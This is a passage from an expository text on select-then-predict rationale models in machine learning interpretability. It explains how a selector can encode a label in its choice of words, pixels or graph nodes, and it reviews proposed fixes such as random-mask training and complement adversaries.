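A rationale can also contain too little information to check claims about the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two models that both give a positive label to a long, mixed review of a book holder, which the reviewer found sturdy but a little too expensive. One selector passes on only the word "nice", so the predictor "simply does as it is told". The other passes on something like a summary of the review. Nobody could tell from the word "nice" whether the product's sturdiness affected the label, because it may have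 influenced the selector's choice of that word. Jacovi and Goldberg find the second model's division of labour much easier to understand. But the disguised model of Zheng and colleagues also produced reasonable-looking rationales, so a good summary does not prove that the selector had not already determined the label.

### Leaving out a reason to save space

Some inputs matter only because they determine which other inputs matter. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) call these control-flow features in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, which studies methods that train a selector and a predictor together to explain data or an existing model. These methods have the same structure as a jointly trained select-then-predict classifier.

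Their medical example is a model that predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. Hospitals measure troponin, a protein that indicates heart injury. If the troponin level is abnormal, a scan of the heart is the best evidence of how serious the patient's condition is. If the level is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector could read the troponin level and pass on the appropriate image. For a patient with a normal level, the doctor would see a chest X-ray as the rationale, without learning that the model had used a blood test to choose it.

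Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favours this kind of omission. The training maximises

E[log q(y | selected features) − λR(s)]

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y, R(s) is a penalty that increases with the number of selected features, and λ is the weight of that penalty. Their Lemma 2 assumes that the true label comes from a decision tree, and that each branch of the tree ends in a different set of relevant features. Under these assumptions, the preferred solution leaves out the features that only determine the branch.

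An example from the paper, with eleven features, illustrates the proof. If feature 11 is zero or more, the label depends on features 1 to 8. Otherwise it depends on features 4 to 10. The selector reads feature 11 and passes on the appropriate set. That set shows which branch applies, so the predictor can predict as well as if it had received feature 11 itself. Adding feature 11 would increase the number of selected features from eight to nine, or from seven to eight, without improving accuracy, so any penalty on length makes it better to leave feature 11 out.

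A smaller example, from Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, shows how much information the omission can conceal. Toss three fair coins, a, b and c, and record each as 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a 90 per cent of the time. If c is 0, the label equals b 90 per cent of the time. The selector passes on a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Someone who knew only the value of a, and not why it had been selected, could predict the label correctly 70 per cent of the time:

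0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time because receiving a also reveals that c is 1, even though c never appears in the rationale.

Lemma 2 describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. The models that Jethani and colleagues trained on artificial data sometimes selected the control-flow feature. The lemma's assumptions are also demanding. If the risk of death depended on the exact troponin level, not just on whether it was normal, the choice of image would not convey all the relevant information, and it might be worth passing the level to the predictor too.

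How much a user loses when a rationale omits a control-flow feature also varies. In a review that reads "interesting, but far too short", the word "but" signals that the second half contains the verdict. A selector that passed only "far too short" to the predictor would omit a kind of control-flow feature, but few readers would feel misled. Omitting the troponin level matters more, because a doctor might want to repeat the blood test. In both cases, the selector determines which evidence counts, but the rationale is real evidence for the label and the predictor still has to interpret it. Control-flow features are therefore a weaker objection than a dominant selector.

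Puli and colleagues offer a single definition that covers both failures. Let x_v be the selected words, and let E_v be 1 when the selector chooses exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. They call a rationale "encoding" if the label still depends on E_v once x_v is known. They prove that this is equivalent to two conditions, which must hold for at least some of the rationales that the selector produces:

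- P(E_v = 1 | x_v) is less than 1, so the words alone do not determine whether the selector will choose them.
- P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) differs from P(y | x_v, E_v = 0), so the selector's choice carries extra information about the label.

The invented film reviews meet both conditions, if we ignore where in the review the word occurs. The selector picks "disappointed" in only 20 of the 100 reviews that contain it. Of those 20 reviews, 90 per cent are negative, compared with 55 per cent of the other 80. A selector that always picked "disappointed" would fail the first condition, because its choice would convey nothing beyond the word itself.

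The definition also applies when the selected word looks like a perfect explanation. Puli and colleagues imagine a review that says, "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector could use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then pass on "terrible", which is usually a clearer sign of a negative opinion. The user would think the reviewer had called the movie terrible, when the word described the day.

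### Selected words that are not enough

Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to test methods for explaining trained networks, so she needed networks whose relevant words she already knew. Select-then-predict models seemed suitable because the selected words should be relevant and the others irrelevant. She found that she could not rely on either assumption, and she uses a small model to show how an unselected word can be essential. The model scores reviews from −1 to 1, using the first rule in the table that applies.

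| Review contains | Selected word | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | −0.8 |
| "good" | "good" | 0.8 |
| None of these | None | 0 |

For "The movie is very good", the rationale is "very" and the score is 1. The word "good" is essential, because without it the model would select nothing and return 0. But the predictor doesn't need to receive "good", because the selector passes on "very" only when "good" follows it. For "The movie is good", the same model selects "good", which is the right explanation. So a developer could read many sensible rationales and still not know whether the next one would leave out something important.

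Camburu proposes feeding the selected words to the whole model as if they were a complete review and checking whether the output stays the same. This is stricter than giving the words to the predictor alone. The predictor returns 1 for "very", but the whole model returns 0, because the selector does not find "very good" in a one-word review. The check needs only one extra run. The opposite fault, a selected word that the predictor does not need, is much harder to rule out. With 20 selected words there are more than a million subsets to try, and Camburu leaves open whether a quicker way exists.

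Her check would also expose the selector in the "Iran" example. Given only "disappointed", the selector would not find "Iran" and so would not pass "disappointed" on, and the label would probably change. But the check would miss the disguised model of Zheng and colleagues. If c′ received just "only", "disappointed" and "short", it would very likely output "negative" again, even if it had originally reached that label because of "Iran". A changed output would also not always mean that the selector had used something hidden, because a neural network may behave unpredictably on a text of one or three words.

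### Models that predict before selecting

Some designs openly make a prediction before selecting the rationale. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the selector predicts the label and uses this prediction to choose the rationale. According to the paper, a selector normally has no direct access to the outcome "it aims to justify" and performs worse as a result. This comes close to granting the critics' account of how the model works. A separate component tries to keep useful text from being left out of the rationale. Zheng and colleagues reply that the selector could pass on all the relevant text along with the first one or two words of the review, and the predictor could use only those opening words, as a code for the label. The fuller rationale would make the code harder to notice.

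FRESH, Jain and colleagues' method that trains its parts separately, is a less obvious case. It has the same overall structure as the model of Zheng and colleagues. Its first classifier corresponds to c′, its rule for extracting words corresponds to s′, and its last classifier corresponds to c. Jain and colleagues also trained a separate network to imitate the rule's selections, much as Zheng and colleagues do to hide c′, but this did not improve their results.

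So FRESH does contain a full-text classifier by design, but that classifier's label may not determine the selection. In the imaginary model, Zheng and colleagues' rule picks words to match the label. The rule in FRESH uses importance scores instead, and a word may get a high score whichever label it supports. For the film review, it might select both "interesting" and "disappointed", which would leave the last classifier something to decide. That classifier also learns from the correct labels, whereas c learns to copy c′. In both FRESH and the imaginary model, the selector is finished before the last classifier starts training, so the two cannot gradually develop a shared code, as they could in joint training.

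The choice of importance score also matters. If the scores are gradients of the predicted label's score, the first classifier's decision directly affects which words get selected. If they are attention weights, FRESH takes them from the second-to-last layer, using the weight each word receives from the special position where the network computes its label. At that layer, the network has not yet produced a label, but it has done most of the processing that leads to one.

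Separate training does not prevent the "Iran" problem, because the predictor can still adapt to the selector even though the selector cannot adapt to the predictor. Suppose the first classifier gives "disappointed" a high importance score mainly in reviews that mention Iran. The extractor will then extract the word mainly from those reviews, and the last classifier will learn that the word is about 90 per cent reliable, just as in joint training.

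One could count how often the first and last classifiers give different labels. Frequent disagreement would show that the last classifier does more than repeat an earlier decision. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because two accurate classifiers will usually agree anyway.

### What a counterexample can prove

Defenders can reply that most of these models are imaginary. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves say that a selector that encodes its answer in the pattern of selected words "may seem unnatural and unlikely". The strength of this reply depends on what the critics are trying to prove.

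One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a select-then-predict model's structure alone makes its rationales explain its decisions. The model of Zheng and colleagues has that structure and satisfies the guarantee, but its rationales are not the reasons for its labels. It is a counterexample even if no one would ever train such a model. The counterexample does not affect Jain and colleagues' narrower claim that the rationale is faithful to the final classifier.

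Showing that a particular trained model's rationales are misleading is much harder. The invented numbers show that a dominant selector could do well on the training objective, but not that training usually produces one or that real reviews contain many word pairs like "Iran" and "disappointed". Lemma 2 is stronger because it identifies the best solution, not just a possible one, but it depends on the data having a tree structure and on training coming close to the optimum. Jacovi and Goldberg support their argument with some tests on trained models, but say that these tests do not prove the predictor uses a hidden signal.

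Zheng and colleagues have one argument that does not depend on how often selectors decide in advance. They think an explanation should help people understand how a model's output depends on its input, which requires knowing how the rationale came from the text as well as how the label came from the rationale. An opaque selector leaves the first step unexplained, even if it collects evidence fairly. This is a reasonable standard for explaining the whole model, but it would rule out nearly every partial explanation, including some that people find useful.

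An auditor who only wants to know that the predictor did not receive a certain word can rely on the guarantee. But a developer who presents the rationale as the reason for a label is also making a claim about the selector, which needs other evidence. The most direct evidence would come from changing words outside the rationale, letting the selector choose again, and counting how often the label changes.

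## How selected text can carry the answer as a code

In the "Iran" example, the selector passed on a word that was at least weak evidence for the label. A selector can also use label encoding, which means conveying the answer to the predictor through which words it selects, beyond anything those words mean. The selected words then need not be evidence for the label at all.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a basic procedure in which the selector predicts the label from the full text and chooses a mask that encodes it. The predictor then recovers the mask from the text it receives and converts it into the label, without using the meaning of the words.

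The selector and predictor could use a code in which the selector passes on a single word, from an odd-numbered position for "positive" and an even-numbered one for "negative". In the thirteen-word film review, "disappointed" is the ninth word, so it would stand for "positive". To signal "negative", the selector could pass on "only", the eighth word. The user would see "only" highlighted beside a negative label and might take it for a sign of reservation. The guarantee still holds, since the predictor received nothing except the word "only" and its position.

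### How much information a mask can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing one of N options can convey at most log₂ N bits. A positive or negative label needs one bit, and one of the ten digits needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

Each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A selector that picks one pixel can convey up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, nearly three times what it needs to name the digit. The same calculation gives an even higher capacity for texts. The longer text in the table has 145 words, the average length of the beer reviews used by Lei and colleagues.

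| What the selector picks | Possible masks | Bits available | Bits needed for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 784 pixels | 784 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| Any 4 of 20 words | 4,845 | 12.2 | 1 |
| A run of 4 in 20 words | 17 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Any 14 of 145 words | About 10¹⁹ | 63 | 1 |
| A run of 14 in 145 words | 132 | 7.0 | 1 |

Requiring the selected words to be consecutive removes most of the capacity, but still leaves several times the one bit needed for a two-way label. Shortening the rationale doesn't solve the problem either, because two possible masks are enough to convey one bit. A developer could close this channel completely only by leaving the selector no choice of mask.

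The spare capacity also makes a code easy to hide. A selector that picks four of 20 words could choose three for their meaning and convey the label by whether the first selected word is in an odd or even position. Most of the rationale would be what a reader expects to see.

These figures are upper limits. They show that the mask can encode the label, not that a trained model uses it this way. The selector and the predictor would need to share a code, and none is specified in advance. Joint training can gradually produce one, as in the earlier example where a full stop became a sign of a positive review.

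### Blanks and closed-up text

The odd-even code works only if the predictor's input shows where the selected word stood, as it does in many models. Replacing the held-back words with zeros marks their positions, provided that no real value is zero. Jethani and colleagues' special value also marks them, because it never occurs in real data. The predictor can then recover the whole mask from the marked positions.

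A blank can even convey the value it hides. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of predicting a café's profit, which depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20 °C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea from 20 °C upwards. The temperature therefore matters every day. But if the selector blanks it out on all warm days and passes it on when it is cold, the predictor will learn that a blank means "warm". The predictor loses no accuracy, but the explanation omits the temperature on every warm day. The effect is starker if the temperature determines the answer directly. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only at 25 °C or above. If the selector blanks out the temperature on all those days, the predictor can infer from the blank that the shop made sales, while the user sees an explanation that omits the temperature.

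The alternative is to remove the held-back words and close up the gaps, so that the predictor receives only a snippet. The snippet doesn't show whether "only" was the eighth word or the third, so the odd-even code fails. It still shows how many words were selected, which words they are and their order. Zheng and colleagues' code of one word for "positive" and two for "negative" would therefore still work without blanks. Fixing the number of words would stop that code, but not one based on the words themselves. For instance, the selector could pass on a word with an even number of letters for "positive" and an odd number for "negative". Almost every review contains both kinds of word. In the film review, "disappointed" (twelve letters) would stand for "positive" and "short" (five) for "negative".

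Closing up the text to remove the blanks does make codes harder to learn. The predictor can no longer rely on a pattern of positions, which works the same way in every text. It has to learn which words stand for which label, and the selector has to find a suitable word in each text. A letter-counting code would be especially hard to learn, because most networks receive words as embeddings, not letters. Punctuation would be more practical, since nearly every review contains both commas and full stops.

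### When a code is the best solution

So far a code has only been possible. Jethani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the training objective positively favours one. The objective is the one from their result on control-flow features: the log-probability of the correct label, minus a penalty for selecting features. Their Lemma 1 has three main conditions:

- The label is a fixed function of the input, with no noise.
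- There are no more classes than input features, or K ≤ D.
- The penalty R increases with every additional selected feature.

The predictor also has to see blanks. Under these conditions, the best solution never selects more than one feature from any input.

The proof begins by counting masks. The number of masks that select at most j of D features is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, j)

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features from D. For j = 1, this comes to 1 + D, which is more than K. There are therefore enough one-feature masks to give every class its own. Because the label is a fixed function of the input, a sufficiently powerful selector can work it out and pick the matching mask.

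Because of the penalty, a solution that sometimes selects two or more features cannot be the best one. Suppose each class is assigned its own feature position, and wherever the old selector picked anything, a new selector picks only the position assigned to the correct class. The predictor can then give the correct label a probability of 1 in all these cases. The log-probability is then 0, its highest possible value, so the prediction is at least as good as before. The penalty is lower wherever the old selector picked several features and no higher anywhere else, so the new solution is better overall.

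Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Let the penalty be 0.01 per pixel. A selector that passes on 50 pixels from the strokes of a digit, and a predictor that gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, would score

log 0.98 − 0.50 ≈ −0.52

A one-pixel code would score 0 − 0.01 = −0.01. The pixels from the strokes are the better explanation, but they score far lower on the objective.

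Under Lemma 1, the single selected feature can still be relevant. If every review contained one word that settled its label, a selector could pass on that word and score as well as one that encoded the label in its choice of word. This is hardly possible with handwritten digits, because no single pixel distinguishes all ten. Jethani and colleagues report that L2X, an existing method of this type, classified 96.0 per cent of digits correctly from one selected pixel, so most of the information must have come from the choice of pixel.

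The condition about noise is the least realistic for reviews, since two drinkers could write nearly the same words and give different ratings. Lemma 3 covers such uncertain labels. The selector can let each mask stand for a set of probabilities instead of a class. To convey the probability of a positive label to the nearest percentage point, it would need 101 masks. A text of 145 words has enough masks with at most one selected word, since there are 146 of them. For a text of 20 words, the selector would need to select up to two words, which allows 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 masks. Lemma 3 is weaker than Lemma 1, because it establishes only that such a code exists, not that it is the best solution.

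The condition about the penalty also excludes some models. Dai and Goebel penalise any departure from a target, such as 10 per cent of the text, so shrinking the rationale to one word would not improve their selector's score. The selector could still use the allotted words as a code, but this would help only where words chosen for their meaning left the predictor less accurate than it could be. A code could have added little on film reviews, where their model lost only 0.2 percentage points from reading a tenth of the text. The model lost more than 11 points on small pictures, and a good code would have recovered much of that loss, which suggests that training had not found one.

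### Codes that a reader would not expect

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation "Trojan" if it carries information in a way its reader would not expect. They describe three ways this can happen with highlighted text.

The mask alone may encode the label. A selector could highlight words near the beginning of a review for one class and near the end for the other, or highlight more than half the words for one class and fewer for the other. The predictor would need to see the blanks left by unselected words, or at least the number of selected words, but it could ignore the words themselves.

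The selected text may instead encode the label in arbitrary tokens, such as commas for one class and full stops for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg also mention the number of capital letters and the distance between dashes. A reader who saw only a highlighted comma would suspect something was wrong, but the code is harder to recognise when the tokens seem relevant. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which calls the problem "degeneration", describes a model trained with Lei and colleagues' method to judge reviews of a beer's appearance. The model tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". These look like a sensible rationale because colour is part of a beer's appearance. The paper treats them as a sign of a code because most reviews begin by describing the colour, whatever the verdict. This is suggestive, but some drinkers may really prefer certain colours.

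The third way is to make one class the default. A spam filter might select "lottery" or "prize" from spam and an ordinary word such as "Tuesday" from other messages. The predictor would learn to answer "not spam" whenever it received no typical spam word. The highlighted "Tuesday" would look like the reason, although the real reason would be that the message contained no spam words. This seems less troubling than a code made of commas, because the absence of spam words is good evidence that most people would accept. But highlighting can't show that absence, because it can only mark words that are present.

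How a Trojan explanation harms users depends on what they use it for. Jacovi and Goldberg list three uses. Someone may want to dispute a decision by saying that the highlighted words do not support it. A developer may want to find out whether an error arose because the model picked the wrong words or because it misread the right ones. And someone who does not know the answer may use the highlights to decide how far to trust the model. If the mask encodes the label, the first two people will argue about or try to repair something that played no part in the decision. The third could reject a decision that the selector reached on good grounds because the highlights look meaningless, or accept one reached on bad grounds because they look sensible.

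A developer cannot rule out Trojan explanations by listing them, because the possible codes are, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, "limitless", and whether an explanation is a Trojan depends partly on what its reader expects.

### Naming the class with an irrelevant node

Lemma 1 depends on the predictor seeing which positions are blank. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) contains a more recent theorem that does not, because its code uses the identity of the selected item. The theorem concerns networks that classify graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the links are chemical bonds.

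The networks have the same two-part form as a select-then-predict model:

f(G) = g(e(G))

The selector e reads the whole graph G and picks part of it, and the predictor g labels the graph from that part.

Azzolin and colleagues illustrate their theorem with graphs made of red and blue nodes, linked at random. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are not linked to anything. Since these two nodes are the same in every graph, they cannot help distinguish a positive graph from a negative one.

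Yet a model can classify every graph correctly while showing only the violet or the green node. The selector counts the red and blue nodes. If there are more blue nodes, it sends the predictor the violet node, and otherwise it sends the green one. The predictor outputs "positive" when it receives violet and "negative" when it receives green.

| Blue nodes | Red nodes | Rationale | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
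| 7 | 5 | Violet node | Positive |
| 4 | 5 | Green node | Negative |

The colours could just as well have the opposite meanings. If the selector and the predictor both swapped green and violet, the new model would give every graph the same label as before but select a node of the other colour as the rationale. Two equally accurate models could therefore show the same node as the reason for opposite labels.

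The green and violet nodes form an anchor set, which has one node for each class, all of them present in every graph. The general result, Theorem 1, assumes that such a set exists, that the label is a fixed function of the graph, and that the selector makes clear-cut choices and always selects something. Under these assumptions, a model that uses the anchor nodes as a code reaches the lowest possible expected loss in five existing designs.

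The loss function of SMGNN, one of these designs, shows why. It has three terms: the classification error, a penalty of λ/n for each selected node in a graph of n nodes, and a term that vanishes when every node is either fully selected or fully unselected. The first graph in the table has 14 nodes, including the green and violet ones. The code makes no errors and selects one node, so its loss is λ/14. This is the lowest possible loss, because the selector must pass on at least one node. A rationale that showed the actual evidence, all seven blue nodes and all five red ones, would also make no errors, but its loss would be 12λ/14.

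Azzolin and colleagues point out that background pixels in pictures and punctuation in texts play much the same part as nodes that occur in every graph, so requiring such nodes is less artificial than it may seem. They also prove a second theorem that relaxes this requirement. Each class has its own group of patterns, each made of one or more nodes, and no pattern belongs to two groups. Every graph must contain at least one pattern from the group for its class, but the patterns need not occur in all graphs or have any connection with the true reason for the label. If the true reason has at least as many nodes as the largest pattern, the code's expected loss is no higher than that of showing the true reason. For instance, if a group of six atoms made a molecule toxic, a code made of irrelevant patterns of up to three atoms would do at least as well as showing those six atoms.

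Lemma 1 describes every best solution, but Theorem 1 establishes only that at least one best solution is a code. There may be others, and Azzolin and colleagues say that training can instead lead to a model with informative explanations. The theorem also doesn't cover designs that must keep a fixed share of the nodes. It mainly adds to the critics' case by showing that removing the blanks would not be enough, because a comma still differs from a full stop after the text is closed up, just as a green node differs from a violet one.

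### Encoding as conditional dependence

All these codes fit the definition of encoding from Puli and colleagues, which does not refer to what a reader expects: the label still depends on the selector's choice once the selected words are known. To write this in symbols, they treat a rationale as a pair (v, a), in which v is the set of selected positions and a is the content at those positions. Receiving the pair means learning two facts: that the input has content a at positions v, and that the selector chose exactly those positions. With xᵥ for the content at v, and Eᵥ = 1 for the selector's choosing v, this gives

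P(y | rationale = (v, a)) = P(y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1)

Information about the label y can thus reach the predictor through the content or through the choice. The choice adds nothing if

y ⊥ Eᵥ | xᵥ = a

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of". A selector's explanations are encoding if this independence fails for a set of rationales with probability greater than zero.

In one of their examples, patients have either bacterial pneumonia or a common cold. The selector reads the whole medical record, then shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Neither is related to the illness. The following numbers are invented, for 100 patients who are all 170 cm tall.

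| What the selector shows | Patients | With pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Hair colour | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All patients | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Here v is the position of the height in the record and a is 170 cm. The probability of pneumonia is 50 per cent given only that a patient is 170 cm tall, but 90 per cent given also that the selector chose to show the height. The label therefore depends on Eᵥ given xᵥ, so the explanation is encoding. The height by itself has no predictive value, so all the useful information is in the selector's choice to show it.

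If the independence holds, the two sides of the following equation are equal for practically every rationale that the selector produces:

P(y | rationale = (v, a)) = P(y | xᵥ = a)

Puli and colleagues call this the "what you see is what you get" property. If a non-encoding rationale predicts the label well, the content the user sees must also predict it well. The user doesn't need to consider what information the selector had when it chose that content.

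An encoding explanation lacks this property and can baffle users. Puli and colleagues use a noiseless version of the three-coin example, in which the label equals a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. Let a be 0 and b be 1. If c is 0, the selector shows that b is 1, and the label is 1. If someone turns over only coin c, the selector shows that a is 0, and the label becomes 0. The rationale and the label have both changed even though a and b have not, and a user who never sees c cannot find out why.

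Under this definition, a selector that always picks the same positions is non-encoding, because its choice never varies. So is one that chooses between two positions according to random noise elsewhere in the input, because the noise is unrelated to the label. The selector may therefore depend on things the user cannot see, as long as its choice adds no information about the label.

Puli and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that non-encoding explanations reveal all the informative inputs they depend on. Suppose a hidden dial has four equally likely settings, and the label is positive for settings 1 and 2 and negative for settings 3 and 4. A selector shows one irrelevant word for settings 1 and 3 and another for settings 2 and 4. Its choice depends on the dial, an informative input that the user doesn't see. But the probability of a positive label is one half whichever word appears,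 so the choice doesn't encode the answer and the explanation is non-encoding.

A selector that always passed on only the first word of a review would satisfy the definition of non-encoding, though its rationales would usually be worthless. Because the definition concerns only the selector and the data, it establishes whether the choice of words contains extra information about the label, but not whether the predictor uses that information or how it uses the words themselves. A non-encoding rationale can therefore still be a Trojan explanation. If the selector always passed on the first ten words, and the predictor counted their capital letters because angry reviewers tend to use more of them, the choice of words would not encode the label, but few readers would guess how the predictor made its prediction.

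## The case that the design can be repaired

Researchers who accept the critics' objection have proposed two kinds of repair. One keeps the original order, in which the selector chooses text before the predictor gives the label, but changes the training so that less of what the two parts do is hidden. The other reverses the order, so that the model labels the full text and then searches for a passage that supports the label.

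A repair must remove two faults. The first is label encoding, in which the predictor infers the label from which words the selector chose. The second is a dominant selector, which can pick a label using evidence it does not pass on. It needs no code, because it can then pass on a word such as "terrible", which would lead almost any predictor to a negative label.

### Training the predictor on random masks

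A code works only if the predictor learns it, and in joint training the predictor learns it from the selector's own choices. Jethani and colleagues take away that opportunity. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor never trains on the selector's masks. For every training example, the program in effect tosses a fair coin for each feature, passes on the features that come up heads, and blanks out the rest. The predictor q learns to maximise

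E[log q(y | m(x, r))], where each position of r is 1 with probability 0.5

Here x is the input, y is the correct label, r is the random mask, and m(x, r) is the input after masking. The selector learns to maximise

E[log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ‖s‖₀], where s is a mask drawn from the selector

The last term adds a penalty of λ for each selected feature. The whole objective is the same as in joint training, but it now trains only the selector. The program can alternate between the two objectives or finish training the predictor first. Jethani and colleagues found that both ways worked about equally well.

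The coin tosses do not depend on the text, so a random mask contains no information about the label. An odd-numbered word is as likely to be visible in a positive review as in a negative one, so the predictor cannot learn that "odd" means "positive". It can only learn how likely each label is given the content of the visible words. Jethani and colleagues prove that a predictor that fully maximises the first objective gives exactly those probabilities.

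The invented reviews from the "Iran" example show how this changes what the selector gains from each choice. Reviews containing "disappointed" were negative 62 per cent of the time, reviews containing "Iran" 75 per cent, and reviews containing both 90 per cent. For a review with both words, if the predictor gives "negative" probability p, the selector's expected score before the length penalty is 0.9 log p + 0.1 log(1 − p).

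| Training | Words passed on | p | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | "disappointed" | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| REAL-X | "disappointed" | 0.62 | −0.53 |
| REAL-X | "Iran" | 0.75 | −0.40 |
| REAL-X | Both | 0.90 | −0.33 |

In joint training, "disappointed" alone got the top score, because the predictor received that word only when "Iran" was also in the review. Under REAL-X, the selector has to pick both words to match that score. If the penalty is more than about 0.07 per word, picking one word is better, but the best one is "Iran", so the user sees "Iran" whether the selector picks one word or two.

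Control-flow features, which determine which other features matter, benefit in the same way. In the three-coin example, a predictor given only coin a can predict the label with at most 70 per cent confidence, so the selector often scores better by also showing coin c. On artificial data, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature every time.

However, REAL-X still lets the selector make the decision. In the earlier example, the reviewer's day was terrible and the movie was "not great". The selector can still read the verdict from "not great" and score best by passing "terrible" to the predictor. If the reviewer had called the movie great, the selector would have passed "great" instead. The predictor uses each word's ordinary meaning, with no code, but the selector has already decided which way the review goes, and the user sees the wrong reason. REAL-X therefore removes the code but only weakens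 the dominant selector, which can no longer make a weak word stand in for a strong hidden reason but can still choose among words that are strong on their own. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) also concludes that the method seems to help but leaves the underlying problem in place.

In practice, a random mask on a 145-word review nearly always keeps about 60 to 85 words, so the predictor will almost never have trained on a 14-word rationale. Such a rationale is out of distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the predictor was trained on, and the predictor's output on it may be arbitrary. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the predictor has learned to handle every possible subset of the words.

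Sparser random masks would look more like rationales, but this kind of training failed when Liu, Deng and colleagues tried it on beer reviews, because so few of the selected words were relevant. That was a single set of reviews, but Jethani and colleagues tested REAL-X only on artificial data, handwritten digits and chest X-rays, so there is little reason yet to expect it to work well on text. As a compromise, Liu, Deng and colleagues swapped about 30 per cent of the selected words at random. This would make a code less reliable but would not rule one out, because the selector still chooses most of what the predictor receives.

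### The same training as a test

Jethani and colleagues also use random masks to check other people's models. Their test, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator with the same objective as the REAL-X predictor. The tester gives the evaluator the rationales from a finished select-then-predict model and measures how often it predicts the right label. The evaluator should do about as well as the model's own predictor if the content of the rationales predicts the label, and much worse if the predictor has been relying on a code. With the one-pixel rationales for handwritten digits, the evaluator's accuracy fell almost to chance.

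EVAL-X was meant to avoid the flaws of two older tests. One gives the rationales to a classifier trained on complete inputs, not on inputs made mostly of blanks. The other trains a new classifier on the rationales themselves, so its training includes blanks, but it can learn the code just as the original predictor did. The EVAL-X evaluator is trained on incomplete inputs, but never on the selector's choices.

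A good EVAL-X score shows that the selected content is evidence for the label, but not that the selector chose it for that reason. The evaluator would label "terrible" as negative whether the reviewer was describing the movie or the day.

### Penalising what the rationale leaves out

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* aims to prevent codes by using the words the selector leaves out. If a model uses a code, the real evidence usually stays outside the rationale. The paper therefore adds a third network, the complement predictor, which is trained to predict the label from the leftover text. Training rewards the selector for making this adversary fail.

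Let L_p be the predictor's average loss on the rationales and L_c the complement predictor's average loss on the leftovers. The selector's cost gets an extra term:

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

The extra cost is zero if the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least h. Suppose the selector encodes the label by passing on only the first word of a negative review and only the last word of a positive one, and the predictor decodes this with a loss of 0.1. Nearly the whole review is left over, so the complement predictor might also have a loss of 0.1. With h set at 0.5, the extra cost is then 0.5. If the selector instead passes on all the evidence and the predictor's loss stays at 0.1, the complement predictor can do no better than chance between two labels, with a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the extra cost is zero.

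The paper proves that a selection rule is a best solution if it satisfies the paper's conditions for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness. The theorem does not establish that every dataset has such a rule, or that training will find it.

The adversary was tested hardest on the design in which a full-text classifier gives the selector the label to justify. According to the paper, this design makes codes more likely because the selector needs to convey only the label it received. The table gives results on beer reviews when the selector passed on 10 per cent of the words. The last column shows the share of those words that people had also marked as relevant.

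| Model | Accuracy (%) | Selected words also marked by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Lei and colleagues, with adversary | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Selector told the label | 87.1 | 68.4 |
| Selector told the label, with adversary | 86.2 | 85.7 |

A full-text classifier was 87.6 per cent accurate. The selector with access to the label came close to this but chose far more irrelevant words, as expected if it was using a code. Adding the adversary restored the relevant words and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

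One negative review in the paper compares a beer to swamp water. The selector that had access to the label picked a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no" without the adversary, and "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" with it.

The adversary was less successful on shorter reviews that discussed only appearance. It lowered the accuracy of a classifier that read only the leftovers, but only from 85.8 to 73.6 per cent, when guessing would have given about 50. Part of the reason is that the rationales averaged only eight words, which may not be enough to hold all the evidence. People who saw only the leftovers guessed the verdict correctly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent when the leftovers came from Lei and colleagues' model.

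Zheng and colleagues reply that a full rationale can still signal the label through the review's first one or two words. The adversary would then find no evidence in the text outside the rationale.

The complement predictor could detect this code, because in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* the leftover text contains zeros where the selected words stood, and these show whether one or two opening words are missing. If the predictor learned the code, it would predict the label well and the selector's loss would rise. A code based on the identity of the selected words would be harder to detect. Suppose the selector adds a comma to the evidence for a positive label and a full stop to the evidence for a negative one. The leftover text would show that a mark had been removed, but not which one.

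A code would also bring little benefit once the rationale contains the evidence, because the predictor could reach the label by reading the evidence, and the extra comma would only add to the length. Zheng and colleagues are right that the adversary cannot guarantee that the predictor uses the evidence it receives, but their example does not show that training would lead the predictor to ignore it.

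The adversary also encourages the selector to include "Iran" in the rationale. If the word is left out, the complement predictor can use it, and the selector may be penalized. But the penalty disappears once the gap between the two losses reaches h, so the selector can still leave out some of the evidence behind its choice. Comprehensiveness also concerns only which evidence the user sees, so a selector could show everything relevant and still have added one word to sway the prediction.

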